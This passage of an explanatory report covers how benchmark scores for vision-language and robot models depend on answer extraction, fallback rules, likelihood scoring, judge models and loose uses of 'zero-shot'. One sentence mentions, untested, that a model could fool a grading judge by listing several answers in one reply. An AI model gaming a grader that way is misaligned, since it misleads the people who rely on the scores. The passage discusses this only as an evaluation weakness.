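To find out which rule was most accurate, Hasan and Lwowski had people read 130 MMAD replies from Pixtral and Llama, including 110 that the script could not parse. The readers saw the question, the options and the reply, but not the correct answer or any script's result. They recorded which option the model had chosen, if any. Two people agreed on 38 of the 40 replies that both read, and a language model given the same task matched the human label on 127 of 130.

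The model chose an option in only 23% of the 110 unreadable replies, yet the closest-option rule marked 72% of the 110 correct. Marking all 110 wrong was also a mistake, because in 17% of them the model gave the right answer in words, such as "No."

The closest-option rule can also wrongly lower a model's score. The scoring script for PMC-VQA, a set of medical questions, applies the rule to every reply, even when it has already found a letter. On 153 of 600 questions, this replaced a correct letter from Llama with a different option. Overall, the rule lowered Llama's score by 19 points, although it had raised its MMAD score by 22.

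Extracting answers more accurately helps more than improving the fallback rule. MathVista's closest-option rule would have added about 10 undeserved points without the extraction step, and added 0.9 with it. MedVision's *LLM-judge output parsing*, the documentation of a medical imaging benchmark, describes a similar remedy. On a task about measuring tumours and lesions, the benchmark's pattern-matching script rejected 23% of 43,938 replies overall and 85% of the worst model's replies. A second model now rereads every reply, and the benchmark publishes scores from both methods, so readers can tell how much of a poor result comes from formatting.

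### Why strong models hide the problem

A fallback rule matters only when the scoring script can't read a model's answer, and the models at the top of leaderboards nearly always give readable answers. An author who tests a script only on those models will get nearly the same scores from every rule. The choice of rule has the most effect on the scores of small models. Hospitals and factories whose images can't leave the building rely on these scores because they run small models on their own machines.

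Strong models can have scoring problems too. The reasoning model that lost 9.5 points on MMAD had no unreadable answers, so reporting the share of unreadable answers, as Hasan and Lwowski want benchmarks to do, would not have revealed the problem. Strong models can also return nothing, as GPT-5.5 did on 79% of questions in the test without images described earlier. If those had been four-option questions and the scorer had replaced each missing answer with a random guess, the empty responses alone would have earned it about 20 points.

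### Comparing the likelihood of the options

Likelihood scoring avoids unreadable answers because it never reads a reply. The evaluator gives the model the question and options and looks at the probability it assigns to each option letter $\ell_j$ as the next token:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_j \; p(\ell_j \mid \text{prompt}).$$

An older variant leaves the options out of the prompt and compares the probability of each option's full text. This probability is the product of the token probabilities, so longer options tend to score lower. For example, a two-token option with a probability of 0.5 per token scores 0.25, while a five-token option with 0.7 per token scores 0.17. Evaluators can correct for length, which adds another choice to the protocol.

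The letter version depends on the model's next output being a letter. Verma tested this with one 14-billion-parameter text model on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four answer options per question.

| Prompt and scoring | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chat format, no examples, written answer | 77.2% |
| Chat format, five examples, written answer | 75.2% |
| Plain text, five examples, likelihood | 75.8% |
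| Chat format, likelihood of the first token | 21.1% |

The weights and questions are the same in every row, but the scores differ by up to 56.1 points. The last score is below the 25% expected from guessing. A chat model may well start its reply with something other than a letter, and the probabilities of "A" to "D" at that position are then a poor guide to its answer. The three compatible settings score within 2.0 points of one another, not much more than the standard error of about 1.3 points.

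The size of the failure also depends on the model. The gap between written answers and the mismatched likelihood method was 12.6 points for Llama 3.1 and 1.6 for Mistral, though both have 7 to 8 billion parameters. Verma did not establish why. A method that works for one model family can therefore fail badly on another, and checking a few replies would catch the worst cases.

Likelihood scoring can also reflect a model's preference for one answer letter. On OmniMedVQA, Llama 3.2 gave "A" the highest probability on 459 of 600 questions, although "A" was correct only 29% of the time. The model scored 40.3% with likelihood scoring, compared with 56.5% under the closest-option rule.

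### Grading by another model

A judge model can identify which option a reply gives, compare a free-text reply with the correct answer, or assess a reply without being given the correct answer.

Free-text replies usually need another model to judge them. *VISTAQA* (2026), a benchmark that also asks models to mark their visual evidence, compared automatic grading with human verdicts on 250 replies. Exact matching agreed with the human verdicts 52% of the time, no better than chance. GPT-5.4 as a judge reached a kappa of 0.86, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, and a judge with only 14 billion parameters reached 0.84.

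Switching from exact matching to a judge raises some models' scores more than others. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) made this switch for five models of about half a billion parameters on five benchmarks that involve reading text and charts. The average gains ranged from 4.7 to 6.7 points, and the two models that write the longest replies gained the most.

VLMEvalKit, a popular harness (shared software for running many models on many benchmarks), can use either method. According to its *Quickstart* guide, the harness has a judge model extract the answer if the user supplies an access key for one. Otherwise it looks for strings such as "Yes" or "B". Hasan and Lwowski found that it chooses an option at random if extraction keeps failing. Two people who report using VLMEvalKit may therefore have scored the models' replies differently.

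Judge models also differ from one another. In *CLBench-V* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026), five judges graded the same free-text answers from two models. The average score ranged from 0.156 to 0.212 out of 1 depending on the judge, and the smallest judge gave the highest average. All five judges scored the same model well above the other.

In *VisionPsy-Nano*, the new model's score on a test of following instructions was 36.6, 42.3 or 49.4, depending on the judge. Its overall lead over its closest rival stayed between 2.7 and 2.9 points, because judges that gave one model lower scores also gave the other lower scores. The gap varied more on single benchmarks. On MMVet, which has open-ended questions, the rival was 3.7 points ahead with one judge and 0.7 behind with another.

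Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten models grade Gemini 3.1 Pro's replies to 600 difficult questions, with the correct answers provided. The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average. The researchers also measured leniency, the share of a judge's mistakes that credit a wrong reply. Leniency fell from 81.3% with a minimal prompt to 52.4% with a detailed one, and switching the judge model changed it by up to 56.1 points.

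The effect on a benchmark score is smaller than those numbers suggest. A judge with error rate $e$ and leniency $\ell$ shifts the score by

$$e\ell - e(1-\ell) = e(2\ell - 1).$$

With an error rate of 3.5%, the minimal prompt adds about 2.2 points to the score and the detailed prompt adds 0.2. A judge that erred in only one direction would shift the score by 3.5 points. A bad fallback rule can shift it far more, but 3.5 points is enough to change the ranking of models with close scores. The real error rate may be higher, because Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated the judges' own verdict as correct wherever at least 90% of their set-ups agreed. On the 47 replies with less agreement, two judge models gave different verdicts 36.5% of the time.

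Some benchmarks are much less sensitive to the choice of judge. *GraphVerse* (2026), which tests reasoning about graphs, replaced GPT-5.1 with Gemini 3 Flash as judge, and scores on five tasks changed by −0.4 to +0.7. Running GPT-5.1 a second time changed them almost as much.

A newer or larger judge isn't necessarily better. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested Qwen3 judges from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and successive releases of MiniMax's models. Only the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters reliably improved on the previous judge. Benchmark maintainers who replace a judge should therefore regrade the old replies before comparing new scores with old ones.

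### Free-form answers instead of options

If a judge can compare a reply with the correct answer, the evaluator may not need multiple-choice options. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue for this approach in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. The model under test gets only the question and writes an answer, and a second model decides whether it means the same as the reference answer.

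They also object to multiple-choice options because, besides allowing lucky guesses, the options can reveal the right answer. They fine-tuned a small text model to pick the answer from the options alone, with no question or image, and it reached 51% on MMMU-Pro, which has ten options. The options reveal this much perhaps because wrong ones written to fill up a list differ in style from the right one.

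They then tested several scoring methods on hard mathematics problems, where a rule-based program can check written answers. The table gives each method's agreement with that program, again with 0 meaning chance-level agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement.

| Scoring method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Matching to the reference answer, large judge (DeepSeek v3) | 0.98 |
| Matching to the reference answer, small judge (1.7 billion parameters) | 0.97 |
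| Large judge without the reference answer | 0.72 |
| Model under test accepts or rejects each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Likelihood of each option's text | 0.07 |

A small judge model given the correct answer did much better than a large one without it, since comparing two answers is easier than solving the problem. The low figure for multiple choice means it is a poor guide to whether the model can produce the answer unaided, though it may still accurately measure how well the model chooses among options. On general-knowledge and graduate-level science questions, where Chandak and colleagues used human graders as the standard, the best judge models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

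Models usually score lower on free-form answers than when they are given options. On the graduate-level science questions, they lost more than 20 points, and the best reached about 60%. The rankings also changed, and chat models from commercial developers tended to rise. But *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared both forms on 850 question-and-model pairs across six models and found no change in ranking. Accuracy fell from 86.9% with options to between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on which of three judges graded the answers.

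For images, how closely multiple-choice and open-ended rankings agree depends on the benchmark. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, the study of 48 prompt layouts, also ranked its seven models on open-ended versions of three benchmarks. Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.67 on V\*Bench, 0.52 on HRBench-4K and 0.09 on A-OKVQA. A $\tau$ of 0.09 means that the two formats agreed on the order of little more than half of the model pairs. Some of the disagreement may come from the judge, which belonged to the same family as some of the tested models and which the researchers did not check systematically.

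For questions with one short correct answer, matching the response to a reference is better than using multiple choice. It removes lucky guesses and fallback rules, and Chandak and colleagues found that it cost no more, because models write longer replies when they have options to consider. But many existing multiple-choice questions don't suit this method. The team had to drop more than half of theirs because they were too vague without the options or had several right answers, and the remaining questions leaned towards science and technical subjects.

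They also did not test whether a model could fool the judge, for instance by listing several answers in one reply. They suggest publishing multiple-choice scores alongside the judge's scores for now, so that readers will be suspicious of a model that does well only with the judge.

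## What does zero-shot mean for robot models, and how do fine-tuned robot benchmarks compare?

CLIP can classify pet photographs without training on the pet benchmark. Zero-shot use is harder for a robot model because its output is a list of numbers whose meaning depends on the particular arm, cameras and control software. Most robot results labeled "zero-shot" therefore follow substantial training on robot data, and papers differ widely in how closely that data may resemble the test. The uses below range from no robot demonstrations to fine-tuning on the benchmark's own tasks.

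### No robot demonstrations

In *MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), a general vision-language model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, steers a robot arm. The researchers gave it no demonstrations and did not change its weights. The model doesn't output motor commands. It works through a control program:

1. The model splits the instruction into subgoals, each with a test for whether the robot has achieved it.
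2. For the current subgoal, the model receives camera images and the arm's measured position, and proposes a few moves, such as "move forward by 12.20 mm".
3. Ordinary software turns the moves into motion and records what the arm did.
4. Meanwhile, the model checks new images in the background and can cancel the remaining moves, for example if the gripper is holding the wrong object.
5. The model judges whether the subgoal is complete, then goes on, tries again or makes a new plan.

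Li and colleagues tested MotorMind on three suites of LIBERO, the benchmark for a simulated robot arm, and on LIBERO-PRO, a version that rewords the instructions, changes how objects look, moves them or asks for a different task. The table compares MotorMind with CaP-X and $\pi_{0.5}$. CaP-X, in which language models write code for the robot, was the best earlier method without a fine-tuned policy (a policy is a model that chooses a robot's actions). The $\pi_{0.5}$ model, a successor to Physical Intelligence's $\pi_0$, was fine-tuned on LIBERO.

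| System | Unchanged | Reworded | New-looking objects | Moved objects | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MotorMind | 66.7% | 58.3% | 46.7% | 51.7% | 58.3% |
| CaP-X | 13.3% | 26.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, fine-tuned | 98.3% | 98.3% | 95.0% | 36.7% | 23.3% |

Each column for a changed version covers 60 episodes, so the standard errors reach 6 points. Even so, MotorMind was clearly worse than the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks and clearly better when the task changed. It was also slower, taking almost four minutes per episode on the unchanged tasks, compared with six seconds for the fine-tuned model.

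These scores depend on the control program as much as on the model. With the same weights, success on the unchanged tasks fell from 66.7% to 36.7% when Li and colleagues removed the ability to make a new plan, and to zero when they removed planning. Replacing the model with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol raised success to 83.3%. On a real arm, the system put objects into a bowl or box in 95% of 120 trials, and a person interfered in half of the 120.

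### A robot model in unfamiliar places

*GE-Act 2.0* (AgiBot Research Team, 2026) used far more robot data but excluded the test conditions from it. The team defines "zero-shot" as "no evaluation-task fine-tuning, demonstrations, or per-task checkpoint selection". The last condition means the team could not report results from whichever saved version of the model did best on each task, so it used the last saved version, with the same settings, for every task.

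The team also excluded the test scenes, backgrounds, lighting and individual objects from training. Most of the skills were not new, since the training data included recordings of robots picking things up, pouring and wiping. Both test robots were also in the training data. The G1-OP supplied more than half of the data in the last training stage, and the G2-90D supplied less than 2%.

Unlike most VLAs, GE-Act 2.0 is a world-action model: one part predicts images of how the scene will look over the next moments, and another computes the movements that would lead there. The test had 100 real-robot tasks in 20 skill groups. The team trained four models, each with a different amount of data in the final stage, and ran each model ten times per task on each of the two robots, for 8,000 trials in total.

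| Hours of data in the final stage | G1-OP | G2-90D |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 17.1% | 13.4% |
| 1,200 | 22.6% | 21.0% |
| 5,000 | 27.3% | 23.5% |
| 30,000 | 44.1% | 31.1% |

All four models started from components that the team had pretrained on 39,000 hours of video and 32,000 hours of recorded robot movement, so even the 300-hour model had seen much more than 300 hours of data. The models with more data may also have trained for longer, because each ran until it had used its data once or reached the limit of the computing budget. The table therefore shows the combined effect of more data and any extra training in the final stage.

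On the G1-OP, the number of tasks with at least one success in ten trials rose from 39 to 76. The AgiBot team tested only its own models on these tasks, so readers can compare the 44.1% with results from the team's smaller models but not from other teams' models.

Success depended strongly on how many hours of each skill the training data contained. The team left out closing things, which is mechanically easy, and compared the other 19 groups on the G1-OP. The correlation between the logarithm of the hours and the success rate $p$, measured on the logit scale, was 0.80. Each tenfold increase in hours went with a rise of 1.94 in

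$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

On that line, a skill with a 10% success rate would reach about 44% with ten times the data. CLIP-style models show a similar link between concept counts and accuracy.

But hours of data can't be the whole explanation. Wiping had 824 hours and succeeded 76.7% of the time, while sweeping, a similar motion, had 65 hours and succeeded 3.3% of the time. Applying the fitted slope to the result for wiping would predict about 28% for sweeping. Rare skills may also be harder. Zips, for example, had 16 hours and no success in 240 trials. The improvement of single skills as the data grew is better evidence that data matters. Success at straightening objects stayed at zero up to the 5,000-hour model and reached 30% with the largest one.

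A separate test of 295 trials measured whether the robot understood which object the instruction meant. It reached for the right object or container, and no other, in 83.1% of trials, and completed the task in 72.9%. When the instruction used a phrase such as "second from the left", it chose correctly in only 13.3% of picking trials and 26.7% of placing trials. Such phrases appeared in 0.13% of the training instructions.

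Fine-tuning may add little when the test resembles the pretraining data. Lee, Duan and colleagues (2025) report in *MolmoAct* that their robot model scored 70.5% zero-shot on tasks in the SimplerEnv simulator and 71.6% after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning added only 1.1 points because SimplerEnv recreates scenes and tasks from well-known collections of real-robot recordings, and MolmoAct had already trained on recordings of that kind. The AgiBot team didn't fine-tune GE-Act 2.0 on its 100 tasks, so the size of the gap there is unknown.

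### One robot's recordings, then new scenes

In *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026) trained DreamZero on about 500 hours of recordings from one type of robot, the AgiBot G1, which people steered through everyday work in 22 places, including homes, restaurants and offices. They then tested the model in a different geographic location with objects it had not trained on, and called this zero-shot.

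The tests comparing DreamZero with vision-language-action models (VLAs) included seen and unseen tasks, where a task is a combination of a motion and a type of object. If the training data includes folding a red shirt, then folding a black shirt of another size is a seen task. Folding socks is unseen because it needs a different motion. On ten seen tasks, DreamZero scored 62.2% and the best VLA scored 27.4%. On ten unseen tasks, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, they scored 39.5% and 16.3%.

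These figures measure average task progress, which gives partial credit and differs greatly from success rate. Ye and colleagues also trained a version of DreamZero on DROID, a public dataset of varied recordings from Franka robot arms, and ran 40 trials on tasks whose verbs don't occur in that dataset.

| Model | Task progress | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| DreamZero | 49% | 22.5% (9 of 40) |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 33% | 7.5% (3 of 40) |
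| GR00T N1.6, from NVIDIA | 31% | 12.5% (5 of 40) |

The order of the last two models depends on the measure, but differences this small are probably noise. Ye and colleagues noticed that VLAs often tried to grasp an object regardless of the instruction, which counts as some progress on many tasks without completing them.

"Unseen" here means that the tasks did not appear in the robot recordings. DreamZero started as a video generator trained on web-scale video, which very likely included people ironing clothes and untying shoes. The test shows that the model could turn such knowledge into robot movements, which is impressive, but the activities were probably familiar.

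*ZimaBlue* (Joy Future Academy, 2026), a paper on another world-action model, studies how much video pretraining helps. It trains four variants on different data, then trains each one further on DROID with the same schedule. It tests them on 12 combinations of task and scene that were not in the training data, with ten trials per combination.

| Data before the DROID stage | Eight standard tasks | Four tasks with changed lighting, backgrounds or clutter | All 12 |
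|---|---|---|---|
| A general video generator only | 46.7% | 15.0% | 36.1% |
| Plus 6,000 hours from several robots | 57.9% | 22.5% | 46.1% |
| Plus 60,000 hours of first-person video | 82.9% | 35.0% | 66.9% |
| 120,000 hours of such video instead | 87.9% | 57.5% | 77.8% |

All four variants had the same DROID training, so the differences between them come from the earlier data. This makes the comparison a good way to measure pretraining, even though every model is technically fine-tuned for the robot. With about 120 trials per model, each overall score has a standard error of about 4 points, so the trend across the variants is much more certain than the difference between one variant and the next.

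The same test also included DreamZero and $\pi_{0.5}$, in the versions their developers had trained on DROID. They scored 53.6% and 54.4%, so DreamZero no longer had the lead it held in its own developers' test. The developers' test used unfamiliar verbs, while ZimaBlue's standard tasks are mostly about choosing, moving and stacking objects or operating doors and appliances. A lead on one set of "zero-shot" tasks may therefore not carry over to another.

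Developers use different names for similar training stages, so the contents of the training data are more informative than the stage's name. Ye and colleagues call their 500 hours on the AgiBot G1 pretraining, while ZimaBlue's developers call the DROID stage post-training. In both cases the model learned to control the test robot and was then tested on tasks or scenes for which it had no demonstrations.

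### "Zero-shot" after training on LIBERO

Some papers call a test zero-shot even though the model has trained on the original version of the same tasks. *Libra-VLA* (Wei, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses "zero-shot transfer" for models that train on LIBERO and then run on LIBERO-Plus, which changes the camera, lighting, background, wording, object layout, sensor noise or starting position of the arm. Their model scored 79.5% when trained on LIBERO and 82.3% when trained on LIBERO-Plus's own training set.

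The average gain was small, but individual results changed a lot in both directions. Training on the changed scenes raised success under new camera positions from 68.9% to 94.5% and lowered success with reworded instructions from 92.7% to 83.2%. Since the tasks come from LIBERO, the 79.5% is best described as a fine-tuned model's robustness to changes. It doesn't measure how the model would do without task demonstrations.

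Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2026) use "zero-shot" similarly in *VLA-GAUGE* but test further from the training data. They ran 12 released models, all trained on LIBERO, on 270 new simulated scenarios without further training. The scenarios cover six abilities, including spatial reasoning, understanding instructions and combining skills. In-distribution scenarios are new cases within the range of LIBERO's training data, while out-of-distribution scenarios add objects, layouts, wording or combinations that LIBERO lacks.

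The mean score was 22.3%, with 32.9% in distribution and 7.2% out of distribution. The best model, $\pi_{0.5}$, scored 57.0% overall and 45.5% out of distribution. No other model exceeded 33.6% overall. SimpleVLA-RL scored 8.0%, although its published LIBERO score is 99.1%. Nine of the 12 models failed every out-of-distribution trial that required combining skills.

The test's strict time limit may partly explain the low scores. A trial counted as a failure if the robot took more than 1.1 times the average number of steps that people needed. But all models faced the same limit, and $\pi_{0.5}$ still scored much higher.

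The table sets the uses of the word side by side.

| Test | Robot data before the test | What was new | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MotorMind on LIBERO | No demonstrations | The tasks and the arm | 66.7% success |
| GE-Act 2.0 | Tens of thousands of hours, including both test robots | Places, lighting and individual objects | 44.1% success on the G1-OP |
| DreamZero, unseen tasks | About 500 hours on the test robot | Places, objects and motions | 39.5% task progress |
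| ZimaBlue | Data from several robots, then DROID | Combinations of task and scene | 77.8% success |
| Libra-VLA on LIBERO-Plus | LIBERO | Altered versions of the training tasks | 79.5% success |
| VLA-GAUGE, 12 models | At least LIBERO | Scenarios within and beyond LIBERO's range | 22.3% mean success |

The scores can't be used to rank the systems because each row uses different tasks. Only MotorMind was tested in a situation comparable to having a new robot and no recordings from it. The GE-Act 2.0 score is relevant to someone who owns one of the two AgiBot robots and wants to use it in a new building.

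### Why LIBERO scores are so high

LIBERO is a fine-tuned benchmark. Developers train their model on demonstrations of the benchmark's tasks and then test it on the same tasks, with objects at or near their positions in the demonstrations. Of the 15 models that Wei and colleagues list, nine average above 90%, and the top five are between 95.7% and 97.2%. A score of 97% over the usual 2,000 episodes has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so the leading models are hard to tell apart.

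A robot can do well on such a test without working out what the instruction means in the scene. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, point out that the demonstrations for one instruction usually follow much the same path. If $T$ is the task and $\ell$ the instruction, then the remaining uncertainty about the task once the instruction is known is close to zero:

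$$H(T \mid \ell) \approx 0.$$

In three of the four suites, the layout of the scene also identifies the task. Suppose a robot is trained on "put the bowl on the plate" with the bowl always on the left. A policy that moves left when given that sentence fits the demonstrations as well as one that finds the bowl. The test can't distinguish the two, because the bowl is still on the left.

### What happened when objects moved

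LIBERO-PRO separates them by changing the scene or the request. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), who built it, reported that models that scored above 90% on LIBERO could score 0% on the altered tasks.

Part of that evaluation used the wrong instructions. LIBERO-PRO stores each changed instruction inside the file that defines the task, but the released program read the instruction from the file's name, which still had the original wording. In the tests with a new task, the model therefore received the old instruction while the scoring program checked for the new goal, so a model that followed its instruction perfectly would have failed. In the reworded tests, the model never received the rewording, so a high score was not evidence of robustness to wording.

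Chen and colleagues corrected this with a fix that LIBERO-PRO's maintainers recommended. The table shows their results for the official LIBERO version of $\pi_{0.5}$, with 500 episodes per cell.

| LIBERO suite | Standard | Reworded | New-looking objects | Objects swapped | New task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 46.6% | 53.0% |
| Object | 98.6% | 99.0% | 94.4% | 18.2% | 11.0% |
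| Goal | 96.4% | 94.6% | 88.8% | 34.2% | 21.2% |
| Long | 91.8% | 90.8% | 66.8% | 9.4% | 17.0% |

The fault didn't affect the tests with moved objects, because their instructions don't change, so the sharp drop in those scores is still valid. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 did even worse on them, scoring 0.0% to 2.2%, compared with 89% to 96% on the standard tasks. Older scores from the released program for the other two kinds of test, rewording and new tasks, aren't usable. The corrected scores show that $\pi_{0.5}$ handles new wording well but usually fails when the instruction asks for something different.

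To check that the new tasks were possible, Chen and colleagues wrote a simple program that reads the object's name from the instruction and is given the exact position of everything. It succeeded in 90 of 100 trials with new tasks in the Object suite, where $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 11.0%. A second team, Li and colleagues, got similar results for $\pi_{0.5}$ from far fewer episodes. They measured success rates of 36.7% with swapped objects and 23.3% with new tasks, compared with corrected scores of 33.0% and 28.4% averaged over the same three suites.

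Chen and colleagues labelled 381 videos of $\pi_{0.5}$ in altered scenes. In 69% of them, the robot carried out a familiar behaviour, which was the original task, another task from training or a mixture. In 27% it did roughly what the change required, and in only 4% did it move incoherently. A second person labelled 117 of the videos and agreed with the main distinction 91% of the time.

In one test, they swapped the object named in the instruction with another, then moved the other object 10 cm from the named object's usual place. In all nine trials, the robot adjusted its path to the new position and picked up the wrong object. The model had learned to guide the hand with the camera but to choose its target by remembered location.

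Different demonstrations can correct this. On a real arm, Chen and colleagues trained one model on 400 demonstrations with a single layout, and it succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions. It succeeded in 30 when the 400 demonstrations covered four layouts that needed different movements for the same instruction, and in 35 when it was trained on matched pairs of layouts. The score with moved objects depends heavily on the variety of the fine-tuning data, so a low score doesn't mean that the underlying model can't learn to locate objects.

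### The case for fine-tuning before the test

For many robot models and benchmarks, testing without fine-tuning gives no information, even though these problems might lead evaluators to prefer it. Li and colleagues also ran four VLAs on LIBERO without fine-tuning them for it.

| Model | Without LIBERO fine-tuning | With fine-tuning | With fine-tuning, on altered tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct2, a successor to MolmoAct | 0.0% | 100.0% | 62.9% |
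| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 0.0% | 98.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.0% | 98.3% | 51.2% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 0.0% | 31.7% | 19.6% |

Scores that are all zero can't rank the models. The untuned models probably failed because they had no way to connect what they knew to this simulated arm, which has its own cameras and its own meaning for each output number. Fine-tuning supplies that connection, and most users would do it because a laboratory that buys a robot can usually record some demonstrations. The untuned models may still have learned something useful, since $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in more than half of the trials in ZimaBlue's unfamiliar real scenes after training on recordings from the same type of arm.

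The middle column has the opposite problem, with three models scoring within 1.7 points of perfect. The last column, where the tasks differ from the demonstrations, separates the models best. Fine-tuning models under ordinary conditions and testing them under changed ones avoids both extremes.

The AgiBot team's main results for its model GE-Act 2.0 are zero-shot, but the team fine-tuned the model on each simulated benchmark before testing it there, because it had trained mostly on real robots. The team reported these scores separately from the real-robot ones. On RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, models train on 50 demonstrations per task in tidy scenes. Each model is then tested on every task with 100 trials in tidy scenes and another 100 in scenes with random changes.

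| Model | Tidy scenes | Randomised scenes |
|---|---|---|
| GE-Act 2.0 | 88.5% | 81.5% |
| Qwen-RobotManip | 84.7% | 69.4% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 70.7% | 46.0% |
| X-VLA | 68.0% | 21.0% |
| GigaBrain-0.7 | 66.8% | 67.9% |
| StarVLA | 46.5% | 3.2% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 43.6% | 20.7% |

X-VLA and GigaBrain-0.7 score about the same in tidy scenes but 47 points apart in randomised ones. Because all seven models had the same demonstrations, the difference must come from their earlier training, their design or the way their developers fine-tuned them. A zero-shot score would also reflect earlier training and design, but it would depend too on whether a model had happened to train on a similar robot.

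Fine-tuning can also fix failures that a stricter test exposes. Xiao and colleagues collected scenarios in which all 12 models had failed every trial, fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ on demonstrations of some of them, and tested it on the rest. Its score rose by 72.4 points. The test used only six scenarios, so the exact figure means little, but some training was evidently enough to take a model from zero to a good score.

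However, a comparison of fine-tuned models is fair only if the models were tuned with similar care. The AgiBot team ran GE-Act 2.0 itself and took the other RoboTwin scores from the benchmark's public leaderboard and a report by Qwen-RobotManip's developers. Each developer had chosen its own training length, learning rate and way of running the robot, and a rival model might have scored higher if it had been tuned with as much effort as GE-Act 2.0.

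## Why do published scores of the same robot model differ?

Published scores for the same robot model can differ widely even on the same benchmark. On LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes and instructions, *Is Success All You Need?* (Higham, Izzo and colleagues, 2026) cites an average success rate of 85.7% for $\pi_{0.5}$, while Ide and colleagues measured 54.2% to 66.9% across the benchmark's four suites. The scores may come from differently fine-tuned versions of the model. But Ide and colleagues also found that, for some models, test conditions can cause gaps this large even when the weights are held fixed.

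One study tested ten VLAs in simulation, changing one part of the conditions $c$ at a time: the objects' starting positions, the text given to the model, or the number of actions the robot carries out before taking a new observation.

### Moving an object by a few centimetres

In LIBERO's Object suite, a robot picks up a named object, such as a can of soup, and puts it in a basket. Each of the ten tasks has 50 stored starting scenes. In six tasks the named object is in the same place in all 50 scenes, and in the other four its position varies by at most 1.9 cm. These positions are within 5 mm of where the object stood in the demonstrations that come with LIBERO, so the standard score covers almost no positions new to the model.

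Ide and colleagues moved the named object by 4 to 12 cm, in five ways per task, and left the rest of the scene alone. Some of the new positions might be impossible to reach, and failures there would mean nothing. They therefore used a separate model, VLA-JEPA, to choose the positions:

1. VLA-JEPA attempted each of the 50 combinations of task and position 60 times.
2. The researchers kept the 27 combinations on which it succeeded at least 75% of the time.
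3. Five other models attempted the same 27, and each task counted equally in the average.

The table gives their success rates when the robot carries out ten actions between observations. SmolVLA is a small open model, and SmolVLA-LP is a version fine-tuned on LIBERO-Plus.

| Model | Standard positions | Moved positions |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 98.2% | 89.5% |
| SmolVLA-LP | 98.5% | 61.0% |
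| SmolVLA | 94.3% | 36.9% |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 22.1% |
| $\pi_0$ | 87.3% | 12.9% |

$\pi_{0.5}$ and X-VLA score the same when objects are in their standard positions, but their scores differ by 67 points when the objects are moved. In one task, X-VLA succeeded in every episode with the object in its standard position and failed in every episode after the object was moved 8 cm.

The 89.5% can be reconciled with the 18.2% that Chen and colleagues measured for $\pi_{0.5}$ on the same suite when two objects swapped places. They found that the model guides its hand by camera but chooses its target by remembered location. An object that has moved a few centimetres is probably still the one nearest the remembered location, so the model would still choose it.

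### How far to trust the choice of positions

If VLA-JEPA succeeds at a position, the task can be solved there, but if it fails, the task may still be solvable. On one task, a scripted program that was given the exact position of everything succeeded every time at all 21 positions the researchers tried. Some of the 23 combinations they dropped are therefore probably solvable too, and the 27 they kept are the ones that suit VLA-JEPA.

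The score on moved positions depends on the threshold. With a threshold of 50% instead of 75%, $\pi_{0.5}$ scores 86.7% and X-VLA scores 15.7%. With a threshold of 90%, they score 96.0% and 36.1%.

The order of the models is much more stable. Ide and colleagues repeated the selection with each of the five compared models as the reference and with all three thresholds, leaving each reference model out of its own comparisons. The same model came out ahead as before in 90 of the 92 comparisons. Both exceptions used $\pi_0$ as the reference, which had succeeded often enough on only two of the ten tasks. Ide and colleagues also tried five new positions per task. VLA-JEPA passed the 75% mark on 45 of these 50 combinations of task and position, and $\pi_{0.5}$ led X-VLA by 67.6 points.

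It is less clear that testing with moved objects better predicts performance on real robots. In a separate check with five models in SimplerEnv, the ranking on moved objects and the standard ranking agreed equally well with published real-robot results (a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.60 for both), but five models are too few to tell whether one ranking is a better predictor.

### Fine-tuning that leaves the standard score unchanged

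Ide and colleagues then took a version of $\pi_{0.5}$ that its distributors had already fine-tuned on LIBERO, and trained it further on single tasks, using 200 demonstrations per task that a scripted program generated from the standard starting scenes. On one task, the standard score stayed at 100%, while success on moved positions fell from 93.3% to 34.7%. On another, the standard score rose from 97.5% to 100%, while success on moved positions fell from 97.1% to 6.8%.

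They tried seven training recipes on three tasks, varying the number of demonstrations, the length of training and whether to update the whole model or only the part that produces actions. Success on moved positions fell in all 21 cases. Fine-tuning had also changed the scale of the model's inputs and outputs, which can hurt performance by itself. But when they kept the scale fixed, success still fell by 46.8 to 92.2 points.

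The loss was much smaller with LIBERO's own human demonstrations. Over all ten tasks, they lowered $\pi_{0.5}$'s success on moved positions by 6.6 points on average and its standard score by 0.9. The scripted program never rotates the gripper, so its demonstrations may be more uniform than a person's, which could explain the difference. Two laboratories can fine-tune the same model and both publish 100%, yet have robots that behave very differently when an object is moved slightly.

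### Stray text in the instruction

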